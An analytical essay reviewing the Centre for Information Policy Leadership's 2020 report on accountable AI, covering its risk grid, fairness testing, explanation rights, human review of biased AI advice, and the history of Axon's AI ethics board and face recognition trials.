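# The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's 2020 report on accountable AI

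## The report, its authors and its risk-based method

*Hard Issues and Practical Solutions* (2020), a 42-page report by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), argues that existing data protection law can govern most AI, provided that companies scale their safeguards to the risk and regulators read the law flexibly. Data protection law governs what companies and public bodies may do with information about people. Lawmakers wrote much of it before AI came into wide use, and AI strains it because learning systems need large amounts of data, often collected for another purpose, and their results can be hard to explain.

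### Who wrote it and who paid

CIPL is a think tank within the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, now called Hunton. The firm and a group of leading companies founded it in 2001, according to CIPL's *Who We Are*, and it works from Washington, Brussels and London. In 2020 the firm and 90 member companies funded it. Besides research, CIPL offers members discussions with regulators around the world, and its current membership offer invites them to help shape its replies to public consultations. Its 2025 member list includes Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Accenture. The 2020 report uses Google and Accenture as examples of good practice, but the 2025 list does not show whether either was a member in 2020.

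So companies that use personal data helped to pay for advice on how the law should treat them. That doesn't make the advice wrong. People who run compliance programmes know things about them that outsiders don't, and anyone can check CIPL's account of the law against the statute. The funding matters more when CIPL makes a judgment that can't be checked against a statute, such as that a company's own safeguards are good enough or that the flexible reading of a rule is the reasonable one, because its members gain if regulators agree. Those judgments need evidence from other sources.

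CIPL also has close ties to the regulators it addresses. In *Centre for Information Policy Leadership Announces Agreement with Stephen Almond to Join* (2025), CIPL named a serving executive director of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, as its next vice president of policy. Such ties give CIPL a good idea of what regulators will accept, but they also make it harder to treat the views of CIPL and a regulator as independent when they agree.

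### From the first report to the second

The project's first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection in Tension* (October 2018), describes where AI conflicts with data protection law. A company must state why it collects data, but a learning system may reveal uses that nobody foresaw. The company must hold no more data than it needs, but its engineers nearly always want more. It must also explain the logic of certain automated decisions, and some models are hard to explain. CIPL concluded that companies would need "forward-thinking practices" and regulators "reasonable interpretation of existing laws", and it left the details to a second report. In its project plan, CIPL had also promised to acknowledge frankly the issues that existing law cannot resolve.

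Seven events followed. CIPL met Singapore's data protection regulator in November 2018, then European regulators and companies in London in March 2019. In June it held a roundtable in Brussels on the ethics guidelines of the European Commission's expert group on AI. It returned to Singapore in July to meet Asian regulators, and in September it discussed auditing AI with the ICO in London. A design workshop on explaining AI took place in Cebu, Philippines, that December. The last event, in Brussels on 14 January 2020, was an industry workshop on how Europe should regulate AI.

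Three days later CIPL had a full text of *Hard Issues and Practical Solutions* (2020), dated 17 January. CIPL revised this text before publication, which Hunton Andrews Kurth's *CIPL Publishes Report on Tools for Accountable AI* dates to 27 February.

The evidence from these meetings is testimony, which CIPL reports with phrases such as "participants noted" and "some organizations report", without naming or counting the speakers. The companies that attended had an interest in AI governance and a reason to show their programmes in a good light. Companies had at least two sessions to themselves, one in October 2018 and the one in January 2020, and CIPL's event list shows no equivalent for consumer or civil rights groups. CIPL drew no systematic sample of companies and did not measure whether any safeguard reduced errors, discrimination or complaints, so the testimony can establish that a practice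 exists somewhere but not that it is common or that it works.

A further reason for caution is that CIPL's main messages are close to what it already believed. CIPL reports that they emerged from the meetings "with remarkable consistency", but it wrote in *Risk-Based Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence in the EU* (2021) that it had promoted company accountability and a risk-based approach for more than 20 years.

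### Some ideas from data protection law

The main law CIPL measures AI against is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It applies to personal data, which is any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Sensitive data are personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, that have stricter legal protection or carry a higher risk of discrimination.

Purpose limitation, which CIPL calls "purpose specification and use limitation", is the rule that a company that collects data for one stated purpose may not use them for an incompatible one. A shop that asks for an address to deliver a parcel can't then use it for anything it likes. Data minimization limits personal data to what the purpose requires, so the same shop would struggle to justify asking for the customer's religion. With AI, both rules come up in training, when a model learns from data, and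 in deployment, when someone uses the model.

The GDPR requires a company to carry out an impact assessment before it starts high-risk processing. This is a documented review of the planned data use, its risks and the safeguards. Some companies also have a data review board, a committee that examines proposed uses of data or AI and ideally includes outside members. Redress lets a person contest a decision and have it corrected. All three are based on organizational accountability, a company's duty to set up measures that make it comply with the law and to be able to show that they work. CIPL sorts such measures under seven headings in a diagram called the Accountability Wheel.

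### The six messages

CIPL opens the report with six messages. AI is so far-reaching and needs so much personal data that companies and governments must both provide effective protection. Existing law can supply much of that protection if everyone involved applies it flexibly and remains vigilant. Some areas will probably still need new forms of governance and regulation. Engineers, lawyers and others have to work on these problems together. People should have reasonable expectations of AI, especially at the start. Many companies have begun to build accountability programmes, some of them based on CIPL's own Wheel.

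The message about expectations is the most contestable. CIPL argues that humans are rarely consistent, unbiased or able to explain their choices, and that in the long run AI is far more likely to be rational, consistent and fair. It concludes that demanding from the beginning that AI meet standards people cannot meet would hold back useful tools. This is a fair warning against comparing AI with a perfect decision-maker, because a bank that rejects an imperfect lending model is left with loan officers who are also imperfect.

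But the comparison leaves out scale. A biased hiring tool can affect every applicant to every firm that buys it, not just the people who apply to one biased recruiter. CIPL itself lists scale and speed among the features of AI that make fairness harder to secure. It also doesn't say when "the start" ends or who would decide that AI had matured enough for a stricter standard, and it gives no evidence for its long-run forecast.

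### The risk grid

CIPL recommends putting the messages into practice through a risk-based approach that matches the strength of safeguards to the likelihood and severity of harm. A use of AI deserves less scrutiny if the decision is unimportant or harm is unlikely. The aim is to direct scarce staff and money to the uses that could hurt people most. CIPL adds that the approach does not reduce the duty to comply fully with the law.

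To help companies sort their projects, CIPL offers a grid. The vertical axis is the sensitivity of the data, and CIPL marks five steps on it:

- non-personal data
- anonymized data, which no longer identify anyone
- pseudonymized data, in which a code replaces the name
- personally identifiable information
- sensitive data

The horizontal axis is the impact of the use, from "no direct effect" through "specific, non-critical" to "critical impact". To place a project on this axis, it helps to ask what the goal of using AI is, whether the data serve to train the algorithm or to deploy it, and whether the algorithm decides or only recommends. The further a project lies along both axes, the more processes and controls the company should add.

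A song recommender uses a person's listening history, which is personal data, and a bad recommendation wastes a few minutes of the user's time. It belongs fairly high on the first axis and low or in the middle on the second. A system that decides on a patient's treatment uses health data and can do grave harm, so it belongs at the top of both axes. Both placements are sensible.

However, CIPL doesn't set the point at which a project needs an impact assessment, a review board or a veto. Two companies could give the same hiring tool the same risk rating, treat it quite differently, and each claim to have followed the method. The European Law Institute has proposed firmer limits, with lists of prohibited and exempt data uses that would fix both ends of the scale. The EU's AI Act has an annex of high-risk systems, which the study *High Risk Categorisations in GDPR vs AI Act* compares with the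 GDPR's conditions for an impact assessment. Lists stop a company from deciding for itself whether a use or system is covered, but they go out of date and catch some harmless cases, which is the usual argument for a flexible scale.

CIPL also does not explain how the two axes combine, and this matters. In 2018 CIPL described a car whose sensors need to recognise that an object is a pedestrian, but not which pedestrian it is. If the sensors record only shapes and distances, the data are non-personal, yet a mistake can kill. Suppose that a company numbers the steps on each axis, from 1 to 5 for sensitivity and from 1 to 3 for impact (the numbers are not CIPL's), and then multiplies or adds the two numbers.

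| Use of AI | Sensitivity | Impact | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decision | 5 | 3 | 15 | 8 |
| Song recommender | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Car that avoids pedestrians | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

On either calculation, the song recommender needs more safeguards than the car. Even at the lowest impact step, the recommender comes out higher, by 4 to 3 or by 5 to 4. But CIPL itself says song recommendations deserve less attention than pedestrian avoidance. The grid gives that ranking only if impact can override sensitivity, and CIPL states no such rule.

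CIPL presents the grid as a technology-neutral, impact-focused way to analyse a proposed data use, and it chose the car as an example. This weakens the defence that the grid is a data protection tool and that road safety is a matter for other laws, though that defence is partly right, since the GDPR does not cover non-personal data. The problem also extends beyond cars, because the grid lowers the risk rating of any critical decision that rests on anonymized data.

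The grid also has no axis for how many people a system affects or how probable the harm is, although CIPL, in its discussion of fairness, tells companies to consider both. The sensitivity axis sorts data by category, but CIPL (2025) has since pointed to the limits of predefined categories when writing about search engines, which index pages without distinguishing the kinds of personal data on them.

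CIPL adds that the grid should go "hand in hand with a more holistic risk evaluation", because risk may depend on many factors other than the nature of the data. The grid can therefore serve for a first sorting, but the fuller evaluation is the harder task. CIPL admits that companies still need a better understanding of harms for this evaluation, above all of non-material ones such as a loss of privacy. Progress has been slow, and Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi (2025), in *What could possibly go wrong?*, still found conceptual and practical problems in the risk-based approach of EU data protection law.

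### Benefits and reticence risk

CIPL holds that every impact assessment must weigh a project's concrete benefits as well as its harms, and that compelling benefits can override even high risks. Its example is AI that monitors online platforms to prevent terrorism and child abuse. The assessment should also include reticence risk, CIPL's term for what people and society lose when a company drops a project because of its risks.

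CIPL added this passage late. The January text mentions "the risk of not using information" in only half a sentence. By the end of February, the subject had its own headed passage and a line in the table of recommended company practices.

The idea is basically sound, because refusing a project also has consequences, and an assessor who ignores them will refuse too often. If a hospital shelves a tool that would have found tumours earlier, later diagnosis will harm some patients.

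The loss to society from not going ahead is mostly the same thing as the benefit of going ahead. CIPL lists the two separately, so a careless assessor will count the same effect twice. Suppose the hospital puts the value of earlier diagnoses at 10 and the expected harm from false alarms and data leaks at 15. The tool fails the test. If the assessor also enters the lost diagnoses as a reticence risk of 10, the tool passes by 20 to 15, though nothing about it has changed. An assessor can avoid this error by comparing going ahead with not going ahead once, and putting each effect on one side only, but CIPL doesn't tell assessors to do this.

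In CIPL's scheme, the company assesses its own project and may profit from it. Content monitoring is a convenient example because the benefit is public and large. With a hiring tool, the employer saves time while rejected applicants suffer from the errors, and the people who fill in the assessment work for the employer or the vendor. They can put a figure on the savings, but the harm to applicants is often non-material, and CIPL says nobody yet measures such harm well. The assessment can therefore favor the company even if the company is honest.

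CIPL offers partial remedies. It recommends review boards whose outside members are "detached from commercial interests", though it describes outside membership as an ideal, not a requirement. It points to the GDPR's rule that a company should, where appropriate, seek the views of the people whose data it uses. The practices it collected also include keeping a written record of trade-offs, such as "impact on few vs. benefit to society". A regulator that asked for this record could use it to reassess the trade-offs.

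## Fairness, explanation and human review: a hiring tool, a loan and a boarding gate

### A hiring tool that picks only white men

CIPL gives the example of a tool that screens job applicants and picks only white men because it learned from biased data. Hardly anyone would defend this tool, but most cases are less clear, and in those an employer needs to know what the GDPR's requirement of "fair" processing means.

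CIPL argues that nobody has settled what fairness means. To show how much the meaning varies, it took the GDPR's word for fairness in 23 official EU languages and ran each through Google Translate. The German came back as good faith, the Greek as objectivity, and the Spanish as loyalty, allegiance or devotion. This is weak evidence. One of the 23 versions is the English original, and Portuguese is missing. Machine translation of a single term gives its dictionary senses, while lawyers use a phrase like the German *Treu und Glauben* in a technical sense. The EU's Court of Justice also reads the language versions together, so that the same rule applies across the EU.

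Other sources support CIPL's conclusion better. In 2019 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, drafted guidelines that split fairness into 12 elements, including consumer choice, power balance and truthfulness. *Better together*, a law article on human oversight under the AI Act, still treats fairness as having many meanings, including inclusion, equal treatment and the absence of bias.

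CIPL doesn't give its own definition of fairness, but it distinguishes a fair process, which takes account of the effect on people's interests, from a fair outcome, which it describes as "the appropriate distribution of benefits". The distinction is useful because an employer can follow every procedure and still end up with a shortlist of white men. But CIPL doesn't explain which distribution is appropriate, and sensible measures of a fair outcome can give conflicting results. In the following example, the numbers are invented and everyone on the shortlist meets the job's requirements.

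| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Shortlisted | 120 | 40 |
| Shortlisted, as a share of all applicants | 20% | 10% |
| Applicants who meet the requirements | 180 | 60 |
| Shortlisted, as a share of those who meet them | 67% | 67% |

Men do twice as well as women if the employer compares all applicants, but both groups do equally well if it compares only those who meet the requirements. Which comparison is right depends largely on the requirements. The second is a good defence if they describe what the job needs, but not if they copy what past managers liked, because the bias is then in the requirements.

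An employer that never recorded gender can make neither comparison. It knows only that the tool shortlisted 160 people out of 1,000. CIPL's main argument for keeping sensitive data is that a company needs the data to find bias, correct it and check later that it hasn't returned.

### The counterfactual test and its blind spot

Among other tests, CIPL recommends counterfactual testing, in which the tester changes only one variable in an application, such as gender, and checks whether the result changes. If a woman's rejected application succeeds when the form says "male", the tool is using gender.

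The test misses proxies, which are other facts that carry the same information. A tool trained on a company's mostly male hires may mark down graduates of a women's college. When the tester changes "female" to "male", the form still lists the college and the score stays low, so the tool passes. A tool that doesn't use gender as an input passes automatically.

The definition CIPL cites for this test, from Singapore's data protection regulator, is stricter. Under it, a decision is fair if the result would be the same in a world where the person belonged to a different group. In that world the applicant would be a man, who would almost certainly not have gone to a women's college. A tester applying this definition would have to change every fact that depends on gender, and people will disagree about which facts those are, such as whether to remove a career break taken to look after children.

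Proxies are hard for auditors to check. At an event documented in WIDE+'s *Online Roundtable Increasing Transparency to reduce Discrimination in AI assisted Hiring* (2025), the algorithm auditor Gemma Galdón-Clavell explained that new tools use historical data to define an "ideal" candidate and so replicate past hiring. In her view, current rules do not empower auditors to assess all potential proxies. Checking for proxies also requires sensitive data, since a tester can't discover that a college stands in for gender without knowing the applicants' gender.

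### The privacy objection and the law

An employer that records ethnicity to test for bias holds data that a biased manager could misuse or a thief could steal. In the Global Privacy Assembly's *WG on Ethics and Data protection in AI Activity report 41st ICDPPC* (2019), a working group of regulators planned to analyse the risk of demands to maximise data collection in the name of "eliminating" bias (their quotation marks). CIPL concedes that the GDPR prohibits the use of "special categories" of data, such as ethnic origin, unless an exception applies.

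The EU's AI Act created such an exception in 2024. Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk systems (the companies that develop them) process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The exception did not cover employers that only used a hiring tool. In January 2026, while the EU was considering a wider exception, its data protection authorities asked lawmakers to allow such processing only where strictly necessary, with a clear scope and robust safeguards, the National Law Review reported.

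Lawmakers then widened the exception and kept the safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since late July 2026, deletes Article 10(5) and inserts a new Article 4a. This covers the companies that use high-risk systems as well as those that develop them, and it extends to other AI systems and models. A company that relies on it must meet six conditions:

- It can't do the job with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
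- It limits reuse by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- It strictly controls and documents who has access.
- It does not let other parties have the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed these data and why others would not do.

This gives CIPL most of what it wanted. But CIPL also wanted companies to retain sensitive data so that they could monitor a model and fine-tune it later. Under Article 4a, an employer that has fixed its tool must delete the data, and if the vendor retrains the model a year later, the employer may have to collect them again. On a plain reading, the ban on access by other parties also prevents the employer from giving its applicants' ethnicity data to the vendor or an outside auditor, who may be better than the employer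 at finding proxies.

An employer whose hiring tool picks only white men needs Article 4a or another exception to test it for racial bias, because ethnicity is a special category of data. Gender is not, so the employer can test for gender bias under the GDPR's ordinary rules, including data minimization.

Article 4a mostly permits testing for bias, and it creates no new obligation for companies using high-risk systems to look for it. The AI Act does require providers of such systems to look for bias, but for hiring tools this duty applies only from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Until then, an employer that would rather not know whether its tool is biased can choose not to collect the data, though discrimination law still applies to it.

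### A loan

Selection rates help an employer or a regulator, but a rejected person can learn little from them about their own case. For individual decisions, CIPL focuses on transparency and uses a second grid to show how much a decision needs. One axis is the impact on the person, and the other is whether the person can see that the processing is happening.

| | Visible | Invisible |
|---|---|---|
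| **Impactful** | High need | Highest need |
| **Trivial** | Lowest need | Low need |

A loan or an insurance policy belongs in the upper row, and film recommendations in the lower one. CIPL's example of invisible processing is political advertising, where voters may not know that anyone has used their data to choose the ads they see.

Unlike CIPL's risk grid, this one ranks every combination, and the ranking is sensible. But a loan is harder to place than it looks, because it can involve both a visible decision and an invisible one. The applicant knows that the bank is deciding, but may not know that it bought a score from another company, which calculated it from data the applicant has never seen. Applicants are most likely to need help with the invisible decision.

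CIPL also argues that different audiences need different information. A regulator investigating the bank may need the model, the data sets, the inputs and outputs, and the measures against bias. A bank that buys a scoring model needs technical documentation on its accuracy and trade-offs. All this would overwhelm the applicant. CIPL concludes that no fixed list of disclosures can suit everyone. That is right, but companies also benefit from having no list that a regulator could check them against.

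CIPL uses "transparency" more broadly than "explainability", which is the ability to give the reason a system reached a particular result. Transparency also covers how the system works in general, records of the data behind a decision, and notice that AI is involved and how to appeal. A bank can therefore be fairly transparent about a model it can't explain by telling the applicant that software scored them, what data it used and whom to call. CIPL also includes the "articulation of benefits" to individuals and society, though this is closer to marketing and of little use to an applicant who has been refused a loan.

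To show that context matters, CIPL cites Project ExplAIn, a collaboration between the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The project put scenarios to citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence and discuss a question before giving their views. Jurors cared more about accuracy than transparency in the healthcare scenarios, but expected more transparency in job recruitment and criminal justice. A plausible reason is that a patient mainly wants the right diagnosis, while a rejected job applicant, much like a refused borrower, wants to know whether the decision was just and what to do differently next time.

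CIPL's claim that the project "empirically demonstrated" this pattern is too strong. Citizens' juries are a good way to find out what people think after considering a question, but they are too small to measure opinion in a whole country. The preference for accuracy also does not show what a patient wants after a wrong diagnosis, when an explanation may matter a great deal.

### Trade secrets and a €10 phone contract

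CIPL worries that disclosing an algorithm could reveal trade secrets or help people game the system, and it doubts that people would find the code useful. In February 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled on both points. According to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer law blog. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the GDPR requires. Another court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the Court of Justice what the company must do in practice.

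The Court of Justice answered that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because that would be neither concise nor intelligible. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. In an invented example, the company might tell her that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. On these points the ruling matches the views of CIPL, which had recommended such counterfactual explanations in 2020 and had also written that disclosing code would probably not help people.

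The ruling is less favorable to companies on trade secrets. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court of Justice added that national law can't set a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. CIPL's concern is still a legitimate argument, but companies no longer decide for themselves whether it justifies withholding information.

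The ruling also limits a fallback that CIPL proposes. Where a company can't explain a decision well enough, CIPL wants it to build trust in other ways, above all through visible avenues of redress. According to the Court, the explanation must enable the person to understand *and challenge* the decision. A customer who doesn't know which data counted against her can file an appeal, but she can't say what was wrong, so redress for credit decisions depends on an explanation and can't replace it. The customer had a right to a proper explanation even though the case concerned a €10 phone contract, which many people would put near the trivial end of CIPL's grid.

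### A boarding gate

CIPL puts redress ahead of explanation when a facial recognition machine at an airport wrongly refuses to let a passenger board. The passenger wants to catch the plane, so the source code is of no use to them, and learning that the match score fell just below the threshold is of little use. CIPL holds that redress in this case must be nearly instantaneous. Redress needn't always involve a person. For example, a phone that fails to recognise its owner's face lets the owner enter a passcode instead. For a trivial decision, a contact email address may be enough.

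CIPL is right about the boarding gate, but it is an unusually easy case. A member of staff can compare the passport with the passenger's face in seconds, and there is a correct answer and good evidence for it. Nobody can check in this way whether a rejected job applicant would have done the job well.

Fast redress can also hide a pattern of errors. CIPL notes that facial recognition tends to be more accurate for people with lighter skin. If staff wave through every passenger the machine wrongly stops, everyone catches their flight, but passengers with darker skin still have to ask for help more often. The airline will notice this only if it counts who is wrongly stopped. CIPL tells companies to use the errors they uncover to prevent similar ones, which here requires that count.

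### Do human reviewers correct a biased machine?

Redress often means that a person reviews the decision, as the GDPR requires for certain automated decisions with serious effects. CIPL is wary of laws that use people mainly to limit automation, because it fears they would keep AI from ever becoming fairer or more consistent than the human mind. It wants people to be involved throughout a system's life, including designing it, checking the quality of its data, testing its outcomes and handling appeals.

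*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether professionals correct biased advice. A conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first described the experiment.

Gaudeul and colleagues began with 528 people in Italy and Germany, who played the applicants. To simulate work, each added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. Each also received a loan in a game and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and it favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. To build a "fair" model, the researchers first tried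 a fairness toolkit from IBM, one of those CIPL lists, but they could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at once, so they removed both from the data the model used. The fair model still used income, which can be a proxy for gender.

Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had advice from the fair model and 477 had advice from the generic one. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. The researchers warned the generic model's users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

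Despite the warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the biased generic model as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model it became a bias against women. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair model did not reduce nationality bias. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices to the same degree with or without AI.

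They often ignored the model's advice. Even when it was strongest, they took it only about 55% of the time, when a coin toss would have given 50%. Human resources staff with the generic model hired people who had solved 59.9 sums on average, compared with 59.1 for those hired by colleagues without AI. Always following the advice would have raised the figure to 64.8. So they lost most of the benefit of the model's accuracy and still absorbed some of its bias. Ignoring its advice so often probably weakened the effect of its preference for men but didn't remove it.

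The experiment was limited because the work was only five minutes of adding numbers, the stakes were a few euros, and the professionals never met the applicants. But a second experiment supported the same conclusion. University of Washington researchers, who presented their results in October 2025, had 528 Americans screen applicants for 16 kinds of job with simulated AI advice. The participants mirrored the AI's racial bias even when it was moderate, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

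The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Joint Research Centre's unit behind the European experiment, concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. This supports CIPL's view that a person who approves single decisions is a poor safeguard. It also supports CIPL's emphasis on testing beforehand, since the fair model did more to counter gender bias than the reviewers of the generic model. The results are less encouraging for appeals. They don't show that appeals fail, because an applicant who appeals can supply new facts, unlike in the experiment. But the person who hears the appeal may have the same preferences as the reviewers, and often the same employer. Gaudeul and colleagues held follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals and found that they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. The professionals also asked for clearer guidance on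 when to override the AI.

Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that companies monitor the combined outcomes of human and machine decisions, and that reviewers justify their overrides. To monitor outcomes, an employer could compare the tool's shortlist with the one its staff finally approve, separately for men and women. It would need a record of applicants' gender, as it does to test the tool.

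## Axon's police cameras and the practices companies reported

### The Accountability Wheel

Testing a hiring tool for bias takes staff, money and somebody with the authority to withdraw the tool. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership proposes that companies organise such work with its Accountability Wheel, which some already used for their privacy programmes. The Wheel has seven elements, and an appendix to the 2020 report lists what companies said they were doing under each. These are some of the more concrete entries:

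| Element | Practices companies reported |
|---|---|
| Leadership and oversight | A board member responsible for AI; an internal panel of lawyers, technical staff, researchers and business units |
| Risk assessment | Algorithmic impact assessments; human rights impact assessments |
| Policies and procedures | White, black and grey lists of AI uses; pilot tests before release |
| Transparency | Factsheets about a model; telling people that AI made a decision if they might be confused |
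| Training and awareness | Teaching data scientists to avoid bias; examples of problematic AI projects that someone halted |
| Monitoring and verification | Human audits of inputs and outputs; tracking whether a model drifts |
| Response and enforcement | A complaints procedure; a feedback channel |

An employer might put hiring tools on a grey list, so that nobody could buy one without a review. It could also track drift to see whether a vendor's latest update had brought back an old bias.

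Like CIPL's other testimony from its meetings, the appendix names no companies and reports no results. The main text attributes the practices to CIPL's members, while the appendix attributes them to "organizations" at the roundtables. Some entries aren't practices. One is an opinion about regulation, that "prescriptive lists of transparency elements are not helpful".

The entries are also unevenly spread, with 14 under policies and procedures and only four, all brief, under response and enforcement. CIPL wants companies to rely on redress when they can't explain a decision, yet companies reported the least in this category. No entry mentions consequences for a manager who ignores the rules.

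### Software for finding bias

CIPL names Google, IBM and Accenture, which had built software to find bias. Google's Facets displays a data set so that engineers can spot gaps in it, such as a shortage of women among past hires. Its What-If Tool shows how a model's output changes when someone edits the input. Google also promotes model cards, short documents that explain what a model is for and how it performed in tests. IBM's AI Fairness 360 is an open-source toolkit that measures bias in data and models and offers algorithms to reduce it. IBM's Watson OpenScale tracks the results of models in use. Accenture has a fairness tool for its own and its clients' AI projects.

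CIPL took these descriptions from the companies' own publications and gives no results from using the tools. Also, software can measure only the kind of fairness that someone has chosen. A toolkit can compare men and women among all applicants or only among the qualified ones, but someone in the company has to choose which comparison counts and answer for that choice. CIPL recommends impact assessments and data review boards for this purpose.

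### How assessments and boards work together

Some companies carry out impact assessments even where the GDPR doesn't require them, partly to give departments in different countries a common method. Others have developed a separate version for AI. CIPL cites a five-step outline from the Platform for the Information Society, a Dutch organisation. In it, a company maps the benefits, analyses how reliable, safe and transparent the system is, identifies the values and interests at stake, limits the risks, and explains how it weighed the values against each other. The UK's data protection regulator adds that an assessment should be a living document, which means revising it when the system changes.

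An assessment can lead a company to refer a project to its review board, which can then work from the same document. Suppose a bank's project team finds that a new lending model turns down more young applicants than the old one. The team refers the case to the board, which reads the assessment, questions the team and recommends a change. The bank can also consult the board earlier, while the team is still writing the assessment. CIPL expects past decisions to build up into a set of "preapproved" scenarios. Reusing decisions would save time, but if the board got the first case wrong, later projects would repeat the mistake.

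CIPL recommends that when a company sets up a board, the members be independent of the project, bring a range of outside perspectives and ideally come from outside the company. It says management should support the board and give it a structural role in assessments. The board needs a clear, transparent and fairly quick procedure, and the company needs rules to protect its trade secrets from disclosure by outside experts. CIPL also wants the company to write down the values that the board must uphold.

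The advice doesn't include a power to stop a project. In a footnote, CIPL quotes a white paper by Accenture and Northeastern University on the need for an ethics committee to be "sufficiently empowered", but it doesn't explain how much power is sufficient.

### Axon takes its board's advice

CIPL's main example of a board that worked is the AI ethics board at Axon, an Arizona company that makes Tasers and is the largest US supplier of police body cameras. In 2019 the board considered whether the cameras should recognise faces. It concluded that facial recognition was "not currently reliable enough to ethically justify its use", and Axon decided not to sell it on body cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Axon pledges not to add facial biometrics to body cameras*.

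The board had also found problems with three narrower uses: identifying someone who has forgotten their ID, finding missing people, and matching faces against a small "most wanted" list. Besides accuracy, it required evidence of actual benefit and an open, democratic process in any place that adopted the technology.

CIPL calls Axon's decision "a potent example of the value of Data Review Boards". The board gave its advice at the research stage, when a company can still drop a feature cheaply. But Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had already said the previous August that face recognition was not accurate enough to guide police operations. Because the board's advice matched his view, the case shows little about what a board can achieve when management disagrees with it.

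### The Taser drone

Axon wanted to try out Project ION, a Taser weapon that could be attached to a drone or robot, and the board spent more than a year considering the idea. The proposed pilot would have allowed police to use the drone only where it might spare an officer from firing a gun. In May 2022, the board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot.

The former members later explained the vote in a report, which the Policing Project at New York University's law school has summarised. The board took seriously the chance that the weapon would save lives and acknowledged that Axon was willing to adopt safeguards, but the majority did not trust all police agencies to enforce them. Officers had already misused Tasers against children, elderly people and people under restraint. A literature review for the board also found mixed evidence on whether Tasers change how often police use force.

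On 2 June, days after a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan. The company would station Taser drones in schools and other public places and surround these sites with live-streaming cameras. The board had never evaluated this use. Its chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* that he had begged Smith not to go public without consulting the board, "as our operating principles required".

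Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always understood they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. They also listed successes besides the decision on face recognition, including Axon's withdrawal of software that collected data from social media. Eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine who resigned had not. A member could think the drone worth testing and still object to the way Axon bypassed the board.

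The resignations led Axon to halt the drone programme temporarily, which the vote had not done. In September 2022 Axon set up a new advisory council, which it describes as independent. The Markup reported a year later that an Axon executive led the council, that it advised on "a limited number of products per year", and that Axon's website carried none of its reports. The old board's reports also seemed to have disappeared from the site. By then Axon had bought a drone manufacturer, and a spokesperson said that it was still exploring Taser drones but had none for sale.

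### Face recognition returns in Edmonton

In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras with face recognition. About 50 officers wore them, the Associated Press reported. One watch list held 6,341 people the authorities had flagged, for example as violent or as an escape risk, and a second held 724 people with at least one serious criminal warrant. The second list resembles the "most wanted" list that Axon's board had examined in 2019, but the two lists together were large.

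Officers received no alerts, and trained reviewers checked possible matches later, so a false match could not prompt an officer to stop someone on the spot. The police said the system would search for faces only when officers were responding to a call or had started an investigation. It could still scan people on neither list who happened to be near an officer.

Smith argued that the trial was "early-stage field research" and not a product launch. In a statement in Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*, Smith added that the technology had become "significantly more accurate" and that oversight frameworks were clearer. This kind of argument is reasonable because the board objected in 2019 to the technology as it then stood. But Axon also acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Friedman asked Axon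 to disclose its evaluations and wanted more evidence that the technology had improved. Better accuracy can't answer Friedman's other objection, that the police and a vendor had gone ahead without public deliberation by lawmakers.

Axon's main safeguard is that a person must review every match, but human review doesn't catch every mistake. R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026) reports that a false face match put a Tennessee woman in jail for five months in 2025 over frauds in North Dakota, a state she had never visited.

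The police produced an impact assessment, but too late for the regulator to change the trial before it began. Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received it on 2 December, the day Axon and the police announced the trial. McLeod said that the police needed her approval and that the law makes no exception for pilot projects. The police replied that the regulations require them to submit an assessment, not to wait for a response. McLeod warned that the trial might end before the review was finished.

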